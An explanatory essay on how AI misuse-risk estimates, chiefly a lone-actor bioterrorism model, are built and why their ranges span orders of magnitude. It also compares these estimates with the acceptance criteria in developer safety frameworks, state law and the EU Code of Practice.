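# Deciding on AI releases, and reporting the risk, when misuse estimates span orders of magnitude

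## What misuse risk estimates measure and why their ranges are so wide

A misuse risk estimate is a figure for the harm per year that people could cause with an AI system's help. Analysts usually build one by multiplying how often people would attempt something harmful, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success would do. AI developers and governments want these figures because they have to decide whether and in what form a new model is released to the public, and a score on a biology test doesn't show how many people might die. But the ranges are often so wide that the risk looks tolerable at one end and terrible at the other.

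*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI governance research nonprofit GovAI, estimates how many people would die each year in epidemics that lone attackers set off on purpose if AI systems became good enough at coaching people through laboratory work and planning. The estimate is about 14,000 deaths a year, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000.

A developer might promise not to release any model that would bring this toll above 10,000 a year, a figure invented here for illustration. If the central estimate is right, the release would break that promise. At the bottom of the range, the toll would be well under the limit, and at the top, the release would look reckless. Such a limit is an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk above which a developer, a law or a regulator treats a release as unacceptable.

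### What the figure counts

Righetti's scenario is narrow. A "lone" attacker means one person, or a group of up to five, who takes no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An "epidemic" means an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The estimate excludes state programmes, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests reading it as something like a lower bound on the total biological risk. It also assumes that nobody adds new safeguards in response.

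The figure of 14,000 deaths a year is a long-run average, not a forecast for any particular year. In this scenario, the chance of such an epidemic is about 1% a year, so in most years nobody dies, but in a rare year hundreds of thousands or millions could die.

To get there, Righetti multiplies six parameters:

1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money;
2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
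3. the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles without the authorities stopping them;
4. the share who would actually try in a given year;
5. the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

The early parameters differ a lot between kinds of people, so Righetti estimates them separately for biology PhDs with laboratory training (about 150,000 worldwide), people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering (about 20 million) and everyone else with the means (about 200 million), and sums across the groups. The evidence comes from case studies of past plots, comparisons with other rare kinds of violence, interviews, and a survey of 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate prediction), but each overall value is Righetti's own judgement.

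Nobody knows the six values exactly, so each one goes into the model as a range. Righetti then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together and records the result. It does this 100,000 times, and some results come up far more often than others. For many inputs, Righetti assumes a *lognormal* distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of multiples, so a value ten times higher than the median is as likely as one ten times lower. On an ordinary scale, this distribution has a long tail of large values.

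Righetti runs the model once without the new AI capability, as a baseline, and once with it. For an AI to count as having the capability, one trial would have to find that the share of science graduates who can complete a difficult piece of laboratory virology rises by 10 percentage points with AI help, and a second would have to find that AI help lets novices produce a plan that an expert panel rates as satisfactory.

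| | Baseline | With the AI capability | Top of range ÷ bottom, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and not be stopped | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) | 24 |
| Chance per year of a lone-actor epidemic | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) | 85 |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 254 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are graduates without a PhD, and Righetti assumes they are less likely than the PhDs to try.

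The difference between the two death figures, 12,000 a year, is the *marginal risk*, the harm that the AI adds compared with a world without it. Righetti values each death at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US emergency management agency, which gives roughly $100 billion a year before counting any economic damage. The conclusion gives a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion around this. That range looks more like a rounded factor of ten in each direction than a conversion of the death range, since 250,000 deaths at the same value would come to about $2.2 trillion.

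The study gives two versions of the death range. Righetti's summary has 1,200 to 305,000, and the conclusion has 1,000 to 250,000. The summary's version seems safer to quote because the results table also tops out at 305,000. The mismatch is small compared with the 250-fold range itself.

### How to read the range

The range is a *90% interval*. It runs from the 5th *percentile* of the 100,000 simulated answers, the value with 5% of the answers below it, to the 95th percentile, the value with 95% below it. Righetti therefore gives a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 1,200 and 305,000, and a 5% chance that it is higher.

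Statisticians call Righetti's range a credible interval. It describes how unsure a well-informed person is about a quantity that nobody has measured, whereas the margin of error on an opinion poll describes how much the result would vary from one sample to the next.

The 50,000th answer in the sorted pile is the *median*, with half the answers on each side. The *mean*, or *expected harm*, is the total of all the answers divided by 100,000. When the pile has a long upper tail, the two can be far apart. For example, nine answers of 1 and one answer of 991 have a median of 1 and a mean of 100. Righetti labels the 14,000 "expected deaths", which normally refers to the mean, but the number behaves like a median.

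The interval also applies only if AI reaches the stated capability. A developer with borderline test results doesn't know whether its model has reached it, and the interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

### Why the range widens along the chain

Eleven outside reviewers (six subject specialists and five superforecasters) worked through the same model and gave their own ranges, some of which didn't overlap. Their typical interval widens as the chain of estimates gets longer. It spans about one *order of magnitude* (a factor of ten) for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic, and three for deaths. Righetti attributes this to forecasts becoming less certain the more assumptions about the real world they need.

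The arithmetic behind this is worth a moment. Take two independent lognormal inputs, each with an interval whose top is ten times its bottom. Their product has an interval whose top is about 26 times its bottom. It isn't 100 times, because a high draw on one input often meets a low draw on the other. With six such inputs the ratio reaches about 280, which happens to be close to Righetti's 254. (If the inputs tend to be high together, there is less cancelling and the product spreads out further.)

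Under this rule, the widest inputs account for nearly all of the final estimate's width. Righetti's ranges for the number of science graduates and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic are each fourfold, while the ranges for how many people would try and for deaths per epidemic are each a hundredfold. On the logarithmic scale, a hundredfold range adds about eleven times as much variance as a fourfold one, so better census data would barely narrow the final estimate. Righetti likewise attributes the width mainly to uncertainty about how many biology PhDs would ever want to attempt an attack and how bad the worst epidemics get.

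Neither is easy to pin down. For the rate of trying among science graduates, Righetti compared several methods:

- Past plots with chemical, biological or nuclear materials suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people per year.
- Assassination attempts on US presidents, as a stand-in for a rare and extreme act, suggest about 0.1.
- Answers to the survey ran from 0.01 to 100.

Righetti settled on 0.03, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3. The public record is inconclusive, partly because police don't report every plot they foil. It shows about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin in the United States, while some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually have the intention.

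Deaths per epidemic are hard to estimate for a different reason. There is plenty of data on natural epidemics, but a few enormous ones dominate the averages. Most of the sources that Righetti compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding events that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much weight one gives to very rare events.

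The range narrows a little when Righetti adds in the other two groups. In the baseline, the interval for the yearly chance of an attack by a biology PhD runs from 0.02% to 6%, a ratio of 300. The interval for an attack by anyone runs from 0.1% to 8%, a ratio of 80. This happens because adding uncertain quantities lets their errors offset each other in a way that multiplying them doesn't.

Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps can also bias an estimate in a way that its interval doesn't show. Righetti warned the reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", where people give each step a modest probability and forget that whoever passed the earlier steps is unusually able and determined. The product and the interval around it are then too low.

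### A general method, and a warning about its numbers

Righetti's model has much the same structure as a general recipe from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The group works mostly at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and it borrows from nuclear power, finance and aviation. The recipe has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and method.
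2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI, to have something to measure marginal risk against.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI system can do, mostly benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what each parameter would be if an AI system could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The change from the baseline is the "uplift".
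6. Combine everything in a Monte Carlo simulation.

In step 5, the experts first estimate alone, then discuss, then estimate again. For every parameter, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. This can take up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. It produces claims such as "a 90% chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion", which people can compare with a numerical criterion. Aviation already has such criteria. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours.

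Murray and colleagues think their method probably understates risk where rare disasters dominate the total, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes. They also treat parameters as independent when some plainly aren't, since more people would presumably attempt an attack that usually works. And they assume the test results are accurate, even though testers may fail to draw out everything an AI model can do. For these reasons, even the wide intervals from this kind of risk model may be too narrow.

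The same group applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Nine human experts estimated the uplift for one scenario, and language models took the role of experts for the other eight. The human answers match the pattern in Righetti's study. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. Their uncertainty also grew with the AI's capability, which makes sense, because at the top level they were guessing about systems that nobody had yet seen.

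The simulated experts did worse on this point, giving ranges that were narrower than the human experts' and didn't widen steadily with capability. In two scenarios, they estimated lower expected damage with the AI of the time than with no AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' assessment that the AI tools would hinder attackers. But the simulated experts also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones. This cuts off the upper tail and lowers the mean, so estimated risk can fall just because a range is too narrow.

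For reasons like these, Murray and colleagues warn readers not to base decisions directly on the cyber study's numbers without further validation, although they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. They give this warning mainly because the study used simulated experts, so it applies only partly to Righetti's model, which relied on human judgement and human reviewers. But Righetti's model hasn't been validated either, because there has never been a lone-actor epidemic to check it against. Righetti still concludes that an AI system with the stated capability would call for targeted safeguards, and expects that people will have to make such decisions with some of the uncertainty unresolved. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may be better served by the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount than by a single expected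 figure.

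## Reading the acceptance criterion before comparing anything with it

The probability that harm exceeds a certain amount helps a decision-maker only if the acceptance criterion is about such a probability, and many criteria are worded too loosely to tell. For example, a hypothetical promise to keep deaths under 10,000 a year leaves unclear whether the limit applies to the long-run average or the worst year, whether to subtract deaths that would happen without AI, and what to do when the estimate is a range. Righetti's figures could pass or fail depending on the answers.

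In ordinary risk management, people settle these points first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the structure of ISO 31000, an international standard under which an organisation sets its criteria during planning, before it identifies or estimates any risk.

AI developers have mostly written *capability thresholds* instead. These are test results or described abilities that trigger safeguards, and they stand in for a direct measure of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found them in nine of twelve published company policies. Before comparing a harm estimate with a capability threshold, a reader has to work out what level of harm, if any, the threshold is based on.

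### Six questions for any criterion

1. What harm counts: deaths, injuries, money, and from which causes?
2. Does the limit apply to a single incident or to a year?
3. Does it cover all the harm, or only the marginal harm? If marginal, compared with what?
4. Does it apply to one model or to everyone's models together?
5. Which release condition does it assume: internal use, vetted users, a public interface or downloadable weights?
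6. Which summary of an uncertain estimate has to fall below it?

The choice between a yearly limit and a per-incident limit matters most for rare disasters. An attack that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill a million people averages 10,000 deaths a year, the same as 10,000 separate poisonings a year that each kill one person. Under a yearly limit the two count the same, but under a limit of 50 deaths per incident only the attack counts.

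A per-incident limit also changes which uncertainty matters in Righetti's estimate. Every epidemic in that model kills more than 10,000 people by definition, so all of them are far above 50. The remaining uncertainty is how likely an epidemic is. The range for that spans a factor of 85, compared with 254 for deaths per year, because deaths per year also depend on the size of the epidemic.

Subtracting the baseline only lowers Righetti's central figure from 14,000 to 12,000 deaths a year, but the choice of baseline can matter much more. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, most of those 12,000 deaths would already be in the baseline, and a second release would add little. Every developer after the first could then pass a marginal test applied to one model at a time, while the total stayed at 14,000. An industry-wide limit would avoid this, but no developer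 could tell from its own tests whether the industry was meeting it.

Anterola and colleagues account for release conditions with a multiplier. It is 1 for a public interface, lower for restricted access, and can be above 1 for downloadable weights, because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. If vetted access had a multiplier of 0.1 (a figure invented for this example), Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths would fall to 1,200, and the model would meet a limit of 10,000 under vetted access but exceed it with a public interface.

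The last question, which summary of the estimate to compare with the limit, is the one that criteria most often leave unanswered. A skewed estimate can have a median below the limit and a mean above it, and some people would compare the upper end of the interval instead.

### What the developers have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as an outcome in which thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or in which the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition has no time period or probability. OpenAI uses it to choose which capabilities to track, and then sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for each. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared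 with the tools available in 2021. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A group of OpenAI leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and top management makes the final decision.

This version dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting it. But OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds in September, when it rated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

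OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The harms it covers include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. That dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework, yet both documents use almost the same words to describe the model that triggers safeguards in biology and chemistry. So the harm figure alone can't determine that threshold.

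Google's wording is closer to a risk estimate. When Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for models that manipulate people, it described the worrying result as "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues found the same phrase in Google's cyber threshold of that year. "Additional" makes the criterion marginal, and "expected" refers to the mean if Google uses the word in its technical sense. But the phrase gives no number or time period.

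Google's newer version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April, and its *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report from October still has assessments against the framework's two kinds of capability level. To decide whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, Google considers:

- how well the safeguards work;
- how widely it will deploy the model;
- what other public models can do, and with what safeguards;
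- how often related events have happened in the past, and how bad they were.

Google doesn't combine these into a figure, and it acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It can also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks, which is a cost-benefit test rather than a limit on harm. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that Google still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

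Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, starts from outcomes, such as a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Meta then assesses whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to such an outcome. If so, Meta rates the model High or Critical and has to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before release. For cyber scenarios, the baseline is what attackers could do without frontier AI.

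Anthropic's 2025 policy set a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such a weapon. Anthropic wrote at the time that the exact threshold for cyberattacks wasn't yet clear. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, drops the cyber category, although Anthropic still tests for those abilities.

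Some of these thresholds are about abilities and others are about harm, so a model can cross one and not another. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity without reaching Google's, even though both companies seem to have roughly the same danger in mind.

### The figures in state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the clearest numbers. As Anterola and colleagues summarise it, a catastrophic risk is one that materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same figures. These figures define how severe an event must be to count, but they aren't acceptance criteria because they don't limit how likely it may be. That limit depends on the word "material", which has no number attached. A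 lawyer, a regulator and a developer could all accept Righetti's estimate of a 1% yearly chance and still disagree about whether the risk is material.

SB 53 also counts damage from a single incident, so an estimate of annual harm summed over thousands of cyberattacks is a different quantity, even when both are in dollars. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but use the statutory figure as a benchmark for their annual estimate of cyber harm.

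Even a developer's paraphrase of the law can change what counts. OpenAI's example of a systemic risk mentions 50 fatalities and leaves out serious injuries, so an attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 500 would count in California and fall outside OpenAI's example. (OpenAI's definition is open-ended, so it could still include such an attack.)

| | Harm that counts | Per incident or per year | Baseline | Treatment of uncertainty |
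|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 (biology and chemistry) | Test results are a lower bound on what the model can do |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion | Single incident | Tools available in 2021 (biology and chemistry) | The same, plus "appropriate safety margins" |
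| Google | Harm at "severe scale" (2025 wording) | Not stated | No generative AI (cyber, 2025 wording) | A "safety buffer" below the critical level |
| Meta | Large-scale, devastating harm | Not stated | No frontier AI (cyber) | Tests aim at an upper bound of the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Single incident | None | None beyond "material" |

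### The EU Code and its safety margins

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic" risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paraphrases these in a sample company policy as risks that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to things like public health, safety and security (METR, 2025).

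The chapter commits developers to three things that matter when estimates are wide. First, they must write acceptance criteria in advance and justify them. For the main categories of risk, these criteria are measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, which developers can supplement with risk estimates. Second, they must estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they can give a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. Third, they must leave a *safety margin*, a deliberate gap between the estimated risk and the criterion.

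The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after testing, that the tests missed some of what it can already do, and that users get around the safeguards. So the Code, unlike the state laws, addresses uncertainty directly, but it leaves the size of the margin to the developer, and the margin could be very large. The top of Righetti's interval is about 22 times the central estimate, so to keep the top of a similar interval under the invented limit of 10,000 deaths a year, a developer would need a central estimate below about 460. Righetti's baseline without the new AI is already 2,000. With a margin this cautious, the developer couldn't meet a limit on total deaths even by releasing nothing, so only a limit on marginal harm would make sense.

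OpenAI's description of its own margins concerns capability thresholds instead. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did have them.

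This seems like a sensible rule, but it only covers uncertainty about what the model can do. Righetti's range covers only the consequences, assuming the model has the capability. A developer can be very cautious in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and still have no idea whether the threshold is in the right place.

Google and Meta are also cautious mainly in how they assess capabilities. Google uses early-warning tests, designed to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. Meta assesses the "upper bound of the risk" by testing a model with the best available tools and before adding safeguards, so the phrase doesn't refer to the top of an interval. Meta rates a model Critical if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. This includes novel risks whose likelihood or severity it "cannot adequately characterize or bound". That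 is the only one of these company rules under which not knowing the size of the harm counts against a model. Meta doesn't define "adequately", so it's unclear whether a 250-fold range would trigger the rule.

### Should there be a numerical limit on risk?

The alternative to a capability threshold is a *risk threshold*, which states directly how much risk is too much. For example, a developer might promise that its model won't raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 10,000 people by more than 0.1 percentage points. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, the main AI companies committed to setting out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the companies' wordings above don't include a tolerated probability of harm.

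The best-known proposal is *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. So they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding on a release.

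Righetti's study fits the middle step well. A developer with the 10,000-death limit could conclude from the central estimate of 14,000 that the capability is dangerous enough to require safeguards. For a particular model, the developer would then ask whether it had that capability, which the two trials can test, and nobody would need to estimate the number of would-be attackers again.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, argues that risk thresholds are hard to implement reliably. The evidence for this is strong, at least in biology. Some of the ranges that Righetti's reviewers gave didn't overlap, so two honest analysts could reach opposite verdicts on the same release. Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' thresholds into minimum standards based on expected harm, but gave up on setting a number for biological risk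 because the evidence was too limited. They produced one for cyber risk, but describe its inputs as illustrative. A developer that wants to release a model and has a 250-fold range to work with can also probably find defensible inputs that put the estimate under the limit.

Researchers at SaferAI, where most of Murray's group works, have the opposite worry, that capability thresholds leave the tolerated risk unstated. OpenAI's two documents support this worry, because the harm figure fell more than a hundredfold between them while the biological threshold stayed the same.

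Capability thresholds don't avoid the estimation problem either. A company still has to judge whether helping novices make known viruses is dangerous enough to require safeguards, and that judgement depends on the same uncertain quantities as a risk estimate. With a risk threshold, outsiders can at least see the judgement and dispute it. Anterola and colleagues add that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and that a company with weak thresholds puts pressure on other companies to match them.

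On the present evidence, the division of labour that Koessler and colleagues propose looks right for biological risk. The estimates are too uncertain to decide a release on their own, but they're good enough to show that a capability deserves attention, and publishing the tolerated risk would let people check whether the capability threshold matches it. They also think that regulators, not companies, should ultimately set risk thresholds, but neither California nor the EU has set them.

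## Choosing the figure to compare: median, mean or bound

Even when a criterion contains a number, such as the invented limit of 10,000 deaths a year, someone has to decide which figure from a wide estimate to compare with it. There are four usual choices, and each measures something different.

- The *median* suits a reader who wants to know what the estimator considers a middling case.
- The *mean* counts the rare disasters too. It suits anyone who bears the total, such as a government facing many risks at once, because the means of separate risks add up to the mean of the total. Medians don't add up in this way.
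- An *upper bound*, usually the 95th percentile, is a level that harm probably stays below. It suits someone for whom exceeding the limit would be much worse than a needless delay.
- A *lower bound*, usually the 5th percentile, is a level that harm probably exceeds. It suits someone who has to justify a restriction to people who doubt that there is any danger.

In Righetti's range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, the lower bound is below the 10,000 limit, but the median and upper bound are above it. The study doesn't give the mean, but we can work out roughly what it must be.

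### How far the mean lies above the median

Suppose the harm has a lognormal distribution, so that its logarithm follows a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ. Half of the bell curve is below μ, so the median harm is exp(μ). To find the mean, take the average of exp(μ + σz) over a standard bell curve, whose density is proportional to exp(−z²/2). The exponent σz − z²/2 can also be written as σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2. The part with (z − σ) is the same bell curve moved sideways, so its total is still one, which leaves

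mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

On the logarithmic scale, the mean is therefore σ²/2 above the centre, or σ/2 standard deviations. Its percentile is Φ(σ/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The mean is close to the 50th percentile when σ is small and moves into the upper tail as σ grows.

Each end of a 90% interval is 1.645 standard deviations from the centre, so σ is the natural logarithm of top ÷ bottom, divided by 3.29. For a hundredfold interval, σ is 4.605 ÷ 3.29 = 1.40.

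| Orders of magnitude that the 90% interval spans | σ | Mean ÷ median | Percentile of the mean | Share of the mean that comes from above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 64th | 17% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76th | 40% |
| 3 | 2.10 | 9 | 85th | 68% |
| 4 | 2.80 | 50 | 92nd | 88% |
| 5 | 3.50 | 460 | 96th | 97% |

For an estimate that spans one order of magnitude, the choice between median and mean rarely matters. At three orders, the mean is nine times the median, and the estimator gives only a 15% chance that the true value is above the mean. Beyond about 4.7 orders, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile, so it falls outside the interval.

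### $100 billion or $266 billion

Righetti estimates that AI would add about $100 billion of harm a year, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. If the distribution is lognormal with a median of $100 billion, the mean is about $266 billion, and the chance that the harm exceeds $200 billion is about 31%.

OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" includes "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage", which means at least $200 billion. The mean meets this criterion, but the median is half that amount. Righetti concludes that the capability would meet the definition, but gives the definition's figure as $100 billion. The conclusion still holds because the definition also covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and the estimate is 12,000 extra deaths a year. If the definition had only the dollar criterion, the median and the mean would lead to opposite conclusions.

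The $266 billion depends on assuming a lognormal distribution. The three published points (the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile) don't determine the mean. It could be as low as about $100 billion, if every outcome were as small as those points allow, and it has no upper limit. A lognormal is a reasonable default for a product of many uncertain factors, and Righetti's survey tool used it to fill in the reviewers' ranges. But Righetti's death range is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, since the median is 12 times the bottom and the top is 22 times the median. For that estimate, a lognormal fit probably puts the mean too low.

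There is good evidence in the study that the figure of 14,000 "expected deaths" is the median of the simulations, not the mean:

- The caption of the main chart describes the plotted points as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.
- In a test of the laboratory success rate, Righetti gives the baseline median as about 2,000 deaths, which is the same as the baseline's "expected" figure.
- The central values in the table don't multiply to 14,000. A yearly chance of 1.05% times 2.5 million deaths is about 26,000.

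The mismatch in the last point probably arises because the table mixes means and medians. Righetti's range for deaths per epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of 2.7 million, so the table's 2.5 million looks like a mean, while the yearly chance next to it looks like a median.

A lognormal fitted to the whole death range has a mean of about 58,000 deaths a year. Fitting only the median and the top gives about 81,000. For the baseline without the new AI, the whole-range fit has a mean of 8,000. The added harm is then about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. At Righetti's value per death, that is about $435 billion, which is more than $266 billion because the death range is wider than the dollar range. Subtracting the baseline is strictly correct only for means, because the difference between two medians generally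 isn't the median of the difference.

Estimates of "expected harm" made by multiplying point values need the same care. The product is a true mean only if every input is a mean and the inputs are independent. Anterola and colleagues make expected harm the basic quantity in their cyber estimate, but they multiply point values and leave the simulation of ranges for later work.

### Bounds and the burden of proof

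A developer that compares the upper end of an interval with its limit treats a model as too dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise, so greater uncertainty counts against release. Comparing the lower end presumes the model is safe, so greater uncertainty counts in favour of release.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, suggests that developers check whether the mean uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold, depending on how they designed the assessment. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends further testing with a larger sample.

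A trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, shows how the two checks can differ. It randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory work, either with the internet alone or with the internet and language models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group completed all three core tasks. The measured uplift was therefore slightly negative, but with so few successes, a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points.

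If a developer had a threshold of 10 points for this uplift, both the mean and the upper end would be below it. With a threshold of 5 points, the mean would be below and the upper end above, and Raman and colleagues would ask for a bigger trial. (Righetti's own 10-point threshold is for science graduates making an influenza virus, which is a different test.)

A bigger trial can narrow an estimate of uplift, but it can't narrow an estimate of harm much, because it provides no evidence about how many people would attempt an attack or how bad the worst epidemics would be.

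Raman and colleagues also recommend leaving a margin of safety by setting limits conservatively, roughly where an increase in risk becomes "substantial" and before it becomes "severe". Using an upper bound has much the same effect. For a lognormal estimate with a hundredfold interval, the upper end is 3.75 times the mean, so comparing it with the limit is the same as comparing the mean with about a quarter of the limit. A developer that uses both an upper bound and a lowered limit partly counts the same uncertainty twice.

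Anterola and colleagues use a lower bound for the lowest step of their proposed cyber threshold. Testers run a model several times, with a fixed computing budget, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The threshold triggers extra safeguards when the *Clopper–Pearson* lower bound on the rate of complete attacks is above zero. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact confidence interval for a success rate. The lower bound of the usual 95% interval is the success rate at which a model would do at least as well as observed only 2.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs, which gives an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.56.

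Anterola and colleagues chose this rule so that the outcome wouldn't depend on a single noisy result, but a single lucky run can trigger it. The lower bound is zero only when there are no successes, and one success in ten runs gives about 0.0025, so the rule amounts to "at least one success".

The rule is also weak in the other direction, because ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten trials about 60% of the time. With fifty trials, the chance of failing them all drops to 8%. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold therefore has a reason to run few trials. This is why it matters that Anterola and colleagues want the number of trials fixed in advance.

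One could instead require the lower bound to exceed some meaningful rate, such as 5%. Then GPT-5.5 wouldn't trigger the safeguards, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with six successes in ten and a lower bound of about 26%, would. Anterola and colleagues prefer a threshold of zero because nobody has to defend a particular rate, and because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. "At least one success" seems fine for deciding when to look harder, which is the threshold's purpose, but it would be a poor test of whether a model is safe to release.

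### What the median expert hides

Many misuse estimates come from a panel, and pooling the panel's answers requires a second choice between median and mean. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey that Righetti drew on, asking 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert answer of 0.3%.

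This rose to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected that only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model turned out to have done it already. In another scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert's answer was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

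The "median expert" is the middle answer to each question, so it may be a different person each time. A rise in the median from 0.3% to 1.5% doesn't mean that anyone on the panel thought the risk would rise fivefold. The 95% confidence interval around each median in the Institute's chart is easy to misread. It shows how much the median might change with a different sample of experts. With thousands of experts, the interval would be very narrow, even if they disagreed as much as before.

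The 2026 follow-up gives an idea of how much they disagree. Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists almost the same question, except that it also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. A quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, so the middle half alone spans a factor of 200.

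If a decision-maker thinks each of these people is equally likely to be right, the probability to use is the mean of their probabilities. The quartiles imply only that the mean is at least about 0.33%, and it could be much higher. If one of the 77 respondents had answered 50%, that answer would have added 0.65 percentage points to the mean, which is twice the median.

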